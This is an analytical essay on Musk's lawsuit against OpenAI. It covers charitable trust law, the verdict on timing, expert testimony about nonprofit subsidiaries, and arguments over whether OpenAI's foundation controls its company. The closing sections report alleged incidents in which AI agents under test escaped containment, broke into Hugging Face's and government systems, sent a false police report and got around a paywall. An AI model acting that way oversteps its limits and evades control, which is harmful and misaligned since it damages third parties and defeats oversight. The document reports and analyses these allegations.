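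OpenAI's founding certificate is more formal but gives its directors wide discretion. OpenAI (2025) quoted it in a motion asking the judge to end the case before trial. The certificate says that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and an amendment in April 2020 replaced "open source" with "distribute". The nonprofit's stated purpose includes funding AI research, which does not require it to do the research itself.

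No written contract set conditions on Musk's donations. At a hearing in early 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without one. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that Musk's relationship with Altman was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

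OpenAI also argued that Musk had never given it the money. He made most of his gifts through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise the fund on which charities to support. His earliest gifts went through YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. OpenAI argued that by the time the money arrived, Musk had no legal interest in it and no power to attach conditions to it. It added that no court had ever let someone who gave through a donor-advised fund sue the charity that received the money for breach of trust.

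Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026. The funds had supported OpenAI on Musk's advice, and nobody could name an occasion when they had not. She thought that ruling against him would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them. Traditionally only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, so the decision matters to other donors too. She relied partly on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The court let the donor sue over UCLA's failure to fill the post with someone qualified. But that gift came with written terms, and it would pass to another medical school if UCLA did not meet them.

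The judge then used the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, to assess whether Musk's purpose was specific enough. Under its rules, a gift for a hospital's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to the hospital for medical research does. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. The judge replied that a donor's purpose can be specific even if the charity already pursues it, as a research hospital already does medical research. She found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached his two terms and left it to a jury. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk, so her order means only that a reasonable jury could have agreed with him.

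OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no gifts with donor restrictions, which counted against Musk. Microsoft's executives also testified that they had looked into OpenAI carefully before investing and found no agreement with Musk about a for-profit subsidiary. But in 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing about what the donors wanted, but his guess suggests that Musk's expectation was natural.

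Musk therefore had a reasonable argument that he gave his money for the purpose of developing safe AI for the public's benefit. The evidence that he attached terms about OpenAI's corporate structure was much weaker.

### What the founders said about a for-profit

By 2017 the founders were arguing about how to raise billions of dollars and whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of any for-profit they created. On 20 September Musk told the others to either start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would not pay for a startup. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

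Brockman's private notes suggest that he did not mean it. After talking to Sutskever in November, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a stated public purpose. He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". In another entry he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk by converting it without him, which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In September he had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and by the time of the trial his stake was worth about $30 billion.

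The notes are the most damaging evidence in the case, but they fit a fraud claim better than the claim that went to the jury. They suggest Musk's co-founders let him believe something they doubted. They don't mention a limit on how large a for-profit arm could become. Brockman was worried about turning the nonprofit itself into a company, but the structure OpenAI announced in 2019 kept the nonprofit in legal control.

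The timing is also a problem, because an assurance given in late 2017 could not attach a condition to money Musk had already given. He stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in 2017. After he left the board in February 2018, he gave just under $10 million more, all for office rent, which was about a quarter of his $38 million total. The assurance could have persuaded him to keep paying that rent.

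Musk's proposals also hurt his case. Altman testified that Musk wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his control to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In February 2018 Musk suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Tesla, which would have paid for the research, was already far larger than OpenAI.

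Musk can fairly answer that he insisted throughout these talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", and that discussing a change does not mean accepting it on any terms. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he repeatedly told the jury he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, only against turning a nonprofit into one. But a charitable trust exists for the public, so a donor cannot release a charity from it on his own. If Musk had believed in 2017 that his gifts had created such a trust, he should have doubted whether OpenAI could become a for-profit even under his control.

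William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence with Eddy, said after the trial that only Musk testified to false promises about the structure, and that every other witness who discussed the subject contradicted him. Savitt is not neutral, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) also reported that no "smoking-gun" document had emerged after two weeks of evidence.

### When the company outgrew the nonprofit

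OpenAI's company was clearly large by the time of the trial. Musk's lawyers also argued that it "now effectively controls the nonprofit", in the words of OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The hard question was when this had happened, because Musk generally had three years to sue over a breach of trust from when he knew or should have known of it.

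| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP, the for-profit partnership. Musk does not reply. |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends Musk a draft announcement of the "capped-profit" company. Musk does not reply. |
| 11 March 2019 | Musk asks Altman to say explicitly that he has no financial interest in "the for-profit arm of OpenAI". |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces that it is investing $1 billion. |
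| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft". He also makes his last payment. |
| August 2021 | Three years before the lawsuit |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion. |
| August 2024 | Musk files the lawsuit. |

The 2018 term sheet gave Musk an obvious chance to object. If he believed his co-founders had promised to keep any for-profit small, he could have asked how large this one might become. His reply the following March shows that he knew about the for-profit arm and mainly wanted to distance himself from it.

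Altman told Musk that the investors understood "they should never expect a profit", but there is no evidence that he explained the details of the profit cap or said that the nonprofit was handing over substantially all of its technology. Musk could have read what Altman sent him and imagined a modest company that raised money for research. He said he understood what had happened only when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal.

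This left Musk with a difficult choice between two versions of the promise. If the promise was that the nonprofit would keep its own research, OpenAI broke it in 2019, and he had to explain why he didn't find out before August 2021. If the promise was only that the company would stay small, OpenAI may have broken it later. That would have made it easier to argue that he sued in time, but a promise about size is the version with the least evidence.

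### Whether outgrowing the nonprofit would breach a trust

OpenAI argued that even if Musk's gifts had created a trust, it had kept to the terms. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant testifying for OpenAI, traced the donations and said OpenAI had spent all of them on the mission. OpenAI and Microsoft added that the money had been spent years before Musk sued.

That answers the charge that OpenAI misspent his cheques, but Musk also complained about what happened to the things they had paid for. If a donor gives a museum money for a painting and the museum buys it, the museum has spent the gift properly. The donor could still object if the museum later moved the painting into a company with private investors. OpenAI would reply that its nonprofit received a valuable stake in return. Schizer and Coates argued about whether that exchange was fair.

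Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to unwind the 2025 recapitalisation, remove Altman and Brockman, and make the defendants give up their gains, with the money going to OpenAI's charity. His damages expert put those gains between $79 billion and $135 billion, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that OpenAI hired for the case. That is at least 2,000 times what Musk gave, because the calculation was based on the defendants' gains, not his losses. Shortly before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers doubted whether she had the authority to grant what he wanted, Atkins (2026) reported in *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears*.

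### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival AI business.

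Eddy said that the defence on timing largely overlapped with the defence on the merits, and that the jury agreed with it. The two defences did use much of the same evidence, but a juror could have believed that Altman and Brockman broke their word in 2019 and still have voted against Musk for waiting until 2024. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". He was right that it left his accusations undecided, but time limits make sense in a case like this, because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the time he sued and most of the evidence about the founders' promises was up to nine years old.

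Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer. Musk also needed permission to appeal immediately, because other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished. By 22 May he had asked for permission, and OpenAI had opposed the request.

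The unfinished parts of the case include Musk's antitrust claims about OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him. Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that in July he won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims. Those claims are about competition, so deciding them would not settle what the founders promised. Even if Musk won an appeal on timing, the likely result would be another trial, not a finding that OpenAI had betrayed him.

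### Hemel's survey of large charities

OpenAI also hired Hemel, who teaches at New York University, to assess whether its restructuring, partnership with Microsoft and recapitalisation matched the customs of large American charities. He examined the 100 largest and found that 92 percent had for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. He also testified that a subsidiary larger than its parent was not exceptional, and gave Hershey as an example.

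Musk said he had made it a condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, and the survey is good evidence of what that word ordinarily means. If nearly every large charity in the country owns a for-profit company, a donor who hears that a charity will "remain a nonprofit" cannot assume that it will never own one. The survey therefore undermines the strict version of Musk's claim, that any for-profit arm would have broken the promise. But by the time of the trial, Musk had already accepted that a small for-profit arm was fine.

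The survey does much less to answer the claim he actually made at trial. Its 92 percent figure is the share of charities with at least one subsidiary, and it doesn't measure how large the subsidiaries are, what they do or who shares their profits. The figure would be the same if 92 of 100 universities each owned one company that ran the campus car park, or if those 92 had each moved all their teaching into a company with outside investors.

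Savitt went further, saying that some nonprofit missions need more money than donations can supply and that OpenAI's experts had shown this across the economy. That may be true of some of the charities Hemel studied. But charities also set up companies to limit their liability or protect their tax exemption, so counting subsidiaries doesn't show how many exist to raise capital.

Hemel's point about size depends on how the company and its parent are compared. If a charity owns all of a company worth $30 billion and has no debts of its own, the charity must be worth at least $30 billion too. The company can then be larger than the charity only in a narrower sense, such as having more staff or revenue than the charity's other activities. If the charity owns only part of the company, the company can also be worth more than the charity. Hemel valued Hershey at about $30 billion, and the school's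 trust owns roughly 27 percent of it, a stake worth about $8 billion. OpenAI is in much the same position, and on size alone Hershey is a fair precedent for it.

Hemel found that most of these parents had less control than OpenAI's nonprofit. This is relevant to Musk's worry about the company controlling the nonprofit, but it doesn't show whether the nonprofit has as much control as its mission requires.

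Common practice among charities is also a weak defense for breaking a specific promise. Donors can attach conditions that few other charities accept, and a charity that takes the money has to respect them. If Altman and Brockman had promised in writing to keep the company small, the fact that 92 other charities had made no such promise would not have helped them.

### Schizer on customary practice

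David Schizer, Musk's expert, also testified about custom, but mostly about how a nonprofit's board should behave. He had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees, and he told the jury that a board oversees the managers and does not do their work. Its most important tasks include choosing the chief executive and judging how well that person serves the mission, and it may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it.

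Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, then asked him to assume certain facts about OpenAI, including that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. He said a board also could not accept a chief executive who did not give it complete and reliable information. On the assumed facts, he concluded that OpenAI had departed from customary practice in several important ways, Piedmont Exedra reported.

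Schizer's conclusions were only as reliable as the facts Molo gave him, and the jury never said whether it believed them. Coates said Schizer's opinions were repeatedly mistaken. Musk was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but that is a weak reason to doubt him, since the other side was paying experts too.

In his reported testimony, Schizer objected to how OpenAI's board supervised Altman and to the deals it approved. He could have made the same objections about a company worth $10 million, so his testimony doesn't imply that a charity's company must stay small. He and Hemel could therefore both be right. Large charities commonly own for-profit companies, and their boards can still fail to supervise those companies properly.

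### Four meanings of "small adjunct"

Musk's sentence about the tail and the dog combined several ideas that can come apart. A company might be an adjunct to a nonprofit in any of these senses:

- **Small in size.** The company is worth less, earns less or employs fewer people than the rest of the nonprofit.
- **Limited in function.** The company earns money or provides services, while the nonprofit carries out the mission itself.
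- **Subordinate in control.** The nonprofit can make the company do what the mission requires and stop it from damaging the mission.
- **Run for the nonprofit's benefit.** The company exists to advance the nonprofit's purposes, through its profits or its work, and not to enrich other people.

The table applies each meaning to OpenAI and to three precedents. A whole-hospital venture, such as St. David's, is a partnership in which a charity shares all its hospitals with a for-profit company.

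| | Small in size? | Limited in function? | Subordinate in control? | Run for the nonprofit's benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | No | Yes | Yes | Partly; other shareholders own about 73 percent |
| Mozilla | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole-hospital venture | No | No | Depends on the agreement | Partly; the partner takes a share of the profit |
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes in law, doubtful in practice | Partly; other shareholders own more than 70 percent |

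None of the four companies is small next to its nonprofit. Hardly anyone thinks the Hershey school betrays its pupils by owning a large chocolate company, yet if size were the test, the school and the Mozilla Foundation would be as open to criticism as OpenAI. It would also have been strange for OpenAI's founders to promise to keep its company small, since they thought AGI might transform the economy and wanted the company because they needed billions of dollars.

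Hershey differs from the other examples because selling chocolate is not part of the school's mission. OpenAI can therefore use Hershey, its best-known example, to answer the complaint that its company is too big, but not the complaint that its nonprofit gave away its work.

Musk's strongest written evidence concerns the company's function and predates any talks about a for-profit. In 2015 the founders agreed that the technology "would be owned by the foundation". The 2019 transfer of the technology to a partnership is hard to reconcile with that, though OpenAI can reply that the nonprofit still controlled the partnership. The agreement may also have been a plan among the founders rather than a condition of anyone's gift. Still, if Musk had a real grievance, this agreement is a better basis for it than the company's valuation.

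Mozilla is a better precedent for OpenAI than Hershey because Mozilla's company does much of the nonprofit's work. So a nonprofit can put its main work in a large company without abandoning its mission. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so no outside shareholders expect a return.

Whole-hospital ventures raise the same two difficulties as OpenAI, because the charity's central work is in the business and outsiders share the profit. American law does not forbid this. The courts and the IRS have asked whether the charity kept control, and their answers have varied with the agreement. OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger formal powers than St. David's had, since it appoints the company's whole board, but Altman's return in 2023 showed that it has trouble using them.

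The witnesses disagreed most about whom OpenAI's company benefits. Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI on preparing for AGI, testified that its focus shifted from research towards commercial products while she was there. In late 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. Under cross-examination, she said that commercial products needed the computing power that AI development requires, but that the mission did not necessarily need it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury that the company was deeply committed to safety and to its mission. Under cross-examination, he said that his equity in the company was worth more than $10 million.

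## Whether building advanced AI makes this arrangement different

Rosie Campbell said that OpenAI's products needed enormous computing power but its mission might not. If she was right, OpenAI had much less reason to build such a large company. OpenAI's leaders have said since 2019 that the mission needs that computing power too.

OpenAI's leaders have said that AGI is unlike anything a charity has owned before. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter opposing the first restructuring plan, collects many of their statements. In 2020 Altman said that a company that built AGI might capture all future value in the universe, and that no one group of investors should have that. He later signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who defend OpenAI's large company usually begin with the cost of building AGI, while its critics begin with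 the effects AGI could have.

### The argument from resources

The case for a large company has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To ensure that AGI benefits everyone, OpenAI has to do research at the frontier, on the most capable models.
2. Frontier research costs more than donors will give.
3. Investors will supply the money only if they expect a return.
4. A large company with outside investors therefore serves the mission, and the nonprofit's shares in it also pay for a very large charity.

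The premise about donors is true. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in gifts as a nonprofit, according to the open letter. In 2024 it had revenue of about $3.7 billion and lost about $5 billion, according to figures cited by Lévesque, the law professor who compared AI companies for the AI Now Institute. It therefore spent roughly $8.7 billion that year, and the gifts would have covered less than a week of that spending.

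Costs have risen since then. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it spent about $126 million a day. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, and a lab with Anthropic's costs would need around 8 percent of that every year. A government could afford to fund such a lab, but OpenAI has never had public funding on that scale.

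OpenAI does need investors, but that need explains why it created a for-profit arm, not why it had to remove the caps on investors' profits in 2025. Microsoft committed $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 on terms that capped its profits and gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI can reply that investors will more readily accept unusual terms for $1 billion than for $40 billion, and SoftBank did make part of its money conditional on a restructuring.

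AI labs could also come to need less outside money. Anthropic's revenue came close to covering its costs in 2026, and a lab that can fund itself can refuse investors whose terms it dislikes. But AI companies keep planning larger data centres, so they may go on raising money even when their existing products are profitable.

### Whether OpenAI has to build AGI itself

The premise that OpenAI has to do frontier research is much harder to establish. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a charity could pursue that without building anything. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI says it will try to build AGI directly but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. Brockman once said of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

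The Charter also explains why OpenAI is trying to build AGI. It states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any effect on how AGI changes society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." This judgement about strategy may well be correct, because people who build the most capable models see problems before anyone else, and governments and other companies listen to them.

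In 2015, Altman justified the strategy by writing that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google's DeepMind was then the only major company explicitly trying to build AGI, so a second lab, run for the public, might have made a large difference.

OpenAI now has several well-funded competitors. If it stopped work, most of its customers would move to Google, Anthropic or another company, and AGI would probably arrive at about the same time. OpenAI's research therefore helps the mission mainly if OpenAI behaves better than the companies that would replace it, or persuades them to behave better. The research could also do harm, because each additional competitor makes it harder for the others to be careful.

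OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. An ordinary company would be very unlikely to promise this, because it would be giving up the market to a competitor just when that market was most valuable.

OpenAI's defence puts more emphasis on distribution. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its structure to pursue its mission in competition with for-profit companies "focused on private gain". It added that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT and that much of what it offers is free. Free access benefits users, but Google also offers a free chatbot and is not a charity, so free access alone doesn't show that a company is charitable. In a later statement, the Not For Private Gain coalition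 objected that if making useful AI tools were the main way to advance the mission, little would separate OpenAI from any other AI company.

The argument from resources therefore depends on who controls the company. If OpenAI makes the same decisions as its competitors, a larger OpenAI mostly gives the world more of what it would have had anyway, plus a very wealthy charity. That charity could do enormous good, but a foundation that held shares in Google could do the same.

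### The argument from control

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The mission concerns how companies build AGI and who benefits from it.
2. The people who run AI companies decide these things, and nobody can overrule them by giving grants to someone else.
3. Competitors, investors and employees who own shares all press those people to move faster than is safe.
4. The nonprofit therefore needs real authority over the company, and the people who exercise it must be independent of the company.

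According to the open letter, no amount of money would advance the nonprofit's purpose more than control over one of the world's leading AI companies. The IRS reasoned similarly in its 1998 hospital ruling, where it did not accept health grants as a substitute for control of the hospital.

The Foundation controls only OpenAI, but its grants can also help other labs. If it paid for a better way to detect deception in AI models, every lab could use the method. But a grant cannot delay a dangerous product. The coalition also doubted that the Foundation would choose its grants impartially. Research that exposed risks in OpenAI's models could cost the company money, while a programme that taught unemployed people to use ChatGPT would bring it customers.

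The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* applies the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's idea of "amoral drift", in which market pressure and weak legal protection gradually lead a company to abandon its social mission. This can happen through a takeover. Suppose a company's shares trade at $90 instead of $100 because it refuses some profitable but harmful business. A buyer can offer $95 a share, start the harmful business and keep the remaining $5. Many shareholders may dislike the harm, but each knows that refusing to sell will not stop the deal, so they sell.

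The Foundation's special shares protect OpenAI from that kind of takeover. However, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 without one. The review cites his return to suggest that AI companies may have been solving the wrong problem by weakening their shareholders, which seems a fair criticism.

The Foundation's wealth also puts pressure on its directors. If they delayed an important model and OpenAI's value fell by 5 percent from $1.25 trillion, a Foundation with 22 percent of the shares would lose nearly $14 billion, many times what it has given away so far. The directors might accept the loss, but they would be choosing between the mission and their own grant budget. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they do not face this choice.

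### Two replies to the argument from control

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the nonprofit still has the authority its critics want. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors under the 2025 conditions, and its safety committee can halt a release. The coalition accepted much of this and called the committee's powers the most important improvement on the first plan.

But the coalition's members also found weak points in the wording. The rule that only the mission counts applies to safety and security, and they regretted that it did not explicitly cover other conflicts, such as lobbying. Lobbying against a law can shape how AGI affects the world as much as releasing a model can. The conditions also define the committee's powers partly by its practice before October 2025, which OpenAI apparently set out in an unpublished document from September 2024. The company had to adopt the Charter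 as its guiding principles, but the promise to stop and help a competitor is not in its certificate of incorporation, where the coalition thinks it must be to be legally binding.

Another reply is that a lab without capital would have no influence. Altman described the problem in 2023 by recalling someone's remark that a nonprofit would do too little and a for-profit too much. The reply works against the view that OpenAI should have relied on donations, but it is a poor argument against a strict safety committee, since a company worth more than $1 trillion can hold back a model for two months without becoming irrelevant. The argument would be stronger if the company held back every model, because its customers and researchers might then start to leave.

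The argument from control is limited because the Foundation controls only one lab, a point neither reply mentions. Suppose OpenAI withheld a model that was good at finding security flaws, and a competitor released a similar one a month later. The public would gain a month to prepare, which is useful but much less than the founders intended. The Foundation's authority is most useful for preventing harm that OpenAI could cause by itself. For example, if OpenAI tests a dangerous model more carefully, competitors can't cancel the benefit.

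### Where the critics differ

Most critics agree that the nonprofit needs more than money, but they disagree about what to do. The coalition opposed the restructuring but concluded that OpenAI had kept most of its ability to pursue the mission, so its members wanted OpenAI to use the new structure properly. They asked for a nonprofit chief executive independent of the company, full-time staff for the safety committee and much more public information.

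Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz put most of the responsibility on the directors, even under OpenAI's stronger 2024 structure, and doubted that regulators had the money to hold them to it. The attorneys general meet regularly with OpenAI, which partly answers that concern, although someone still has to act on what they learn.

*Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* makes a more drastic proposal. It asks California's attorney general to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits, as regulators had done in earlier cases. This would solve the problem of directors who serve on both boards. But if the new nonprofits received only money or ordinary shares, nobody with a charitable duty would have authority over how OpenAI builds AGI. The proposal would fit the argument from control only if an independent nonprofit also received the right to appoint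 the company's directors. That nonprofit would then need people who understood AI well enough to use the right.

### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

Lévesque doubts that any of these arrangements matters much by itself. If structure had a strong effect, OpenAI and Anthropic would behave noticeably better than Google when the public interest conflicts with profit, but she concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

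OpenAI's board plainly acted against investors' interests when it dismissed Altman in 2023, although the decision did not last. Restraint is harder to see than a lack of it, because journalists report the products a company launches but seldom learn about those it drops.

Competition makes the comparison even harder. Suppose OpenAI's structure made its directors willing to delay a model, but they released it because Google had just released a similar one. OpenAI's conduct would look the same as Google's, even though its structure had changed what its directors wanted.

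Her narrower claim, that structure alone does not make AI companies keep their promises, is much better supported. Hardly anyone who has studied OpenAI's structure would disagree with it.

Share offerings could make the problem worse. In *Coming Soon*, an advance summary of the report, Lévesque (2026) predicted that AI companies would have less incentive to put the mission first once they went public. She also saw an advantage, because listed companies must disclose more and activists can buy their shares. Delaware law supports her second point, because it makes it easier for shareholders to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation once it is listed. While OpenAI is private, shareholders need a 2 percent stake to sue, which would cost about $25 billion at its latest reported valuation. If its shares were listed, $2 million worth would be enough. Investors who thought the directors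 cared too much about the mission could also sue.

### Changes to the mission statement and safety teams

OpenAI's critics have tried to judge the structure by what the company has done since 2025. The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses it of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The change probably had little legal effect, though a mission statement does show what managers want to emphasise. The purpose the coalition quoted from the nonprofit's founding documents in April 2025, before the restructuring, already made no mention of safety and was simply to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Long-term safety is also one of the principles in the Charter, which the attorneys general made the company adopt.

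The critics' charge about staff is more serious. They count four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved over roughly two years:

- Superalignment, which worked on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves.
- AGI Readiness, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI.
- Mission Alignment, which promoted the mission inside and outside the company.
- Preparedness, which assessed whether new models had dangerous abilities.

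The *Report Card* cites a careers website for this count, which is a weak source, though Campbell's testimony that OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024 supports part of it. OpenAI may have given the work to other people. If it didn't, closing a group that assesses dangerous abilities would be a strange decision for a lab whose models were becoming more dangerous.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October, when the nonprofit still ran the partnership and the mission legally came before profit in every decision. The weaker arrangement of 2025 therefore cannot have caused those closures. Either the directors thought the work would continue elsewhere, or they did not use their power to protect it.

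### What the safety committee is known to have done

The public knows little about how the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, would become an independent body of the board and had reviewed the safety assessment of a new model, o1. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had reduced a risk. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

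Even a full list of releases would not show whether the committee is effective. If it has approved every model, its members may be agreeing to whatever managers propose, or the committee may be working very well because managers who expect hard questions fix problems before asking for approval. The coalition suggested a practical way to tell the difference, which was for the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the committee had considered only the mission in its important decisions.

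Another concern is whether the committee has enough resources. The conditions require the Foundation to staff it properly, and the coalition thought it unrealistic for part-time directors alone to supervise thousands of employees working on a fast-changing technology. The *Report Card* repeats this point a year later, but it relies on the coalition's original doubts, which are not evidence of what happened in 2026.

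In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied it. The release fell within the committee's responsibilities.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The committee is best known for its power to stop releases, which could not have prevented this because the agents were still being tested. But it also has authority over the company's safety processes during model development and can order the company to reduce a risk, so it could have demanded more secure testing. The structure is better judged by whether the committee did so, or knew enough to ask, than by whether it has ever blocked a product.

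### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been optimistic about the restructuring. He said he had won concessions that would ensure OpenAI gave priority to safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to EyesOnOpenAI (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company.

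California Attorney General Bonta now describes OpenAI very differently. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and of missing or ignoring signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control.

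Some of the conduct Bonta describes has an innocent purpose. Researchers often remove a model's safeguards during testing to learn what it could do if someone else removed them. Testing without safeguards makes secure containment and constant monitoring more important, and Bonta's strongest allegation is that OpenAI provided neither, despite promising both. No court has ruled on this allegation yet.

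The suit's legal grounds do not depend on the 2025 conditions. Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of every kind. The introduction to his complaint does not mention the conditions or the Foundation's charitable duties. It treats the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and compares their responsibilities to those of "any business". *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, likewise describes the case as one about misleading and endangering the public.

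Bonta could instead have brought a case about the Foundation's safety committee. The coalition pointed out in 2025 that the attorneys general can step in if the committee, for commercial reasons, fails to require adequate safeguards. Such a case would have forced a court to examine what the committee knew and did. The suit he filed may make OpenAI's testing safer, but either side could win it without showing whether the nonprofit controlled its company.

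CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The conditions already required senior managers to be available to his lawyers every quarter. Bonta still used subpoenas, and he says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the regular meetings did not give him the information he needed when something went badly wrong.

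### Similar incidents at companies with other structures

OpenAI may not be the only lab whose agents have got out of control. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government health database and tried to hack a university's digital library. They also allege that one Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

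Google and Meta are ordinary corporations controlled by their founders, with no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. If labs with such different structures have similar accidents, the causes probably include things they share, such as highly capable agents, immature methods of containing them and pressure to keep up with competitors. It would be a mistake to blame the Foundation, or the 2025 restructuring, for everything that went wrong at OpenAI in 2026.

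The evidence also does not show that structure has no effect. The incidents the four nonprofits describe at the start of their complaint all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies with special arrangements to protect a mission. Those arrangements may have failed, but the two labs may also run more agents, or look harder for problems and admit to more of them. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason. The company could be reckless or unusually honest, and judging which would require knowing how many tests it ran and what its competitors would have reported if they had counted the same way.

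Comparing OpenAI before and after the restructuring is no easier, because its models became far more capable in the year that followed. It might have had more accidents even if the nonprofit had kept all its old powers.

After the July break-in, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *Report Card*. The request makes sense on either argument about the nonprofit, although a cynic would call it public relations and the critics note that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. A lab that is careful by itself may lose customers, staff and investors to one that isn't, and the Foundation's control of OpenAI can't prevent that. A law that applied to every lab would reduce this risk for all of them, including one whose nonprofit wanted to use its authority.
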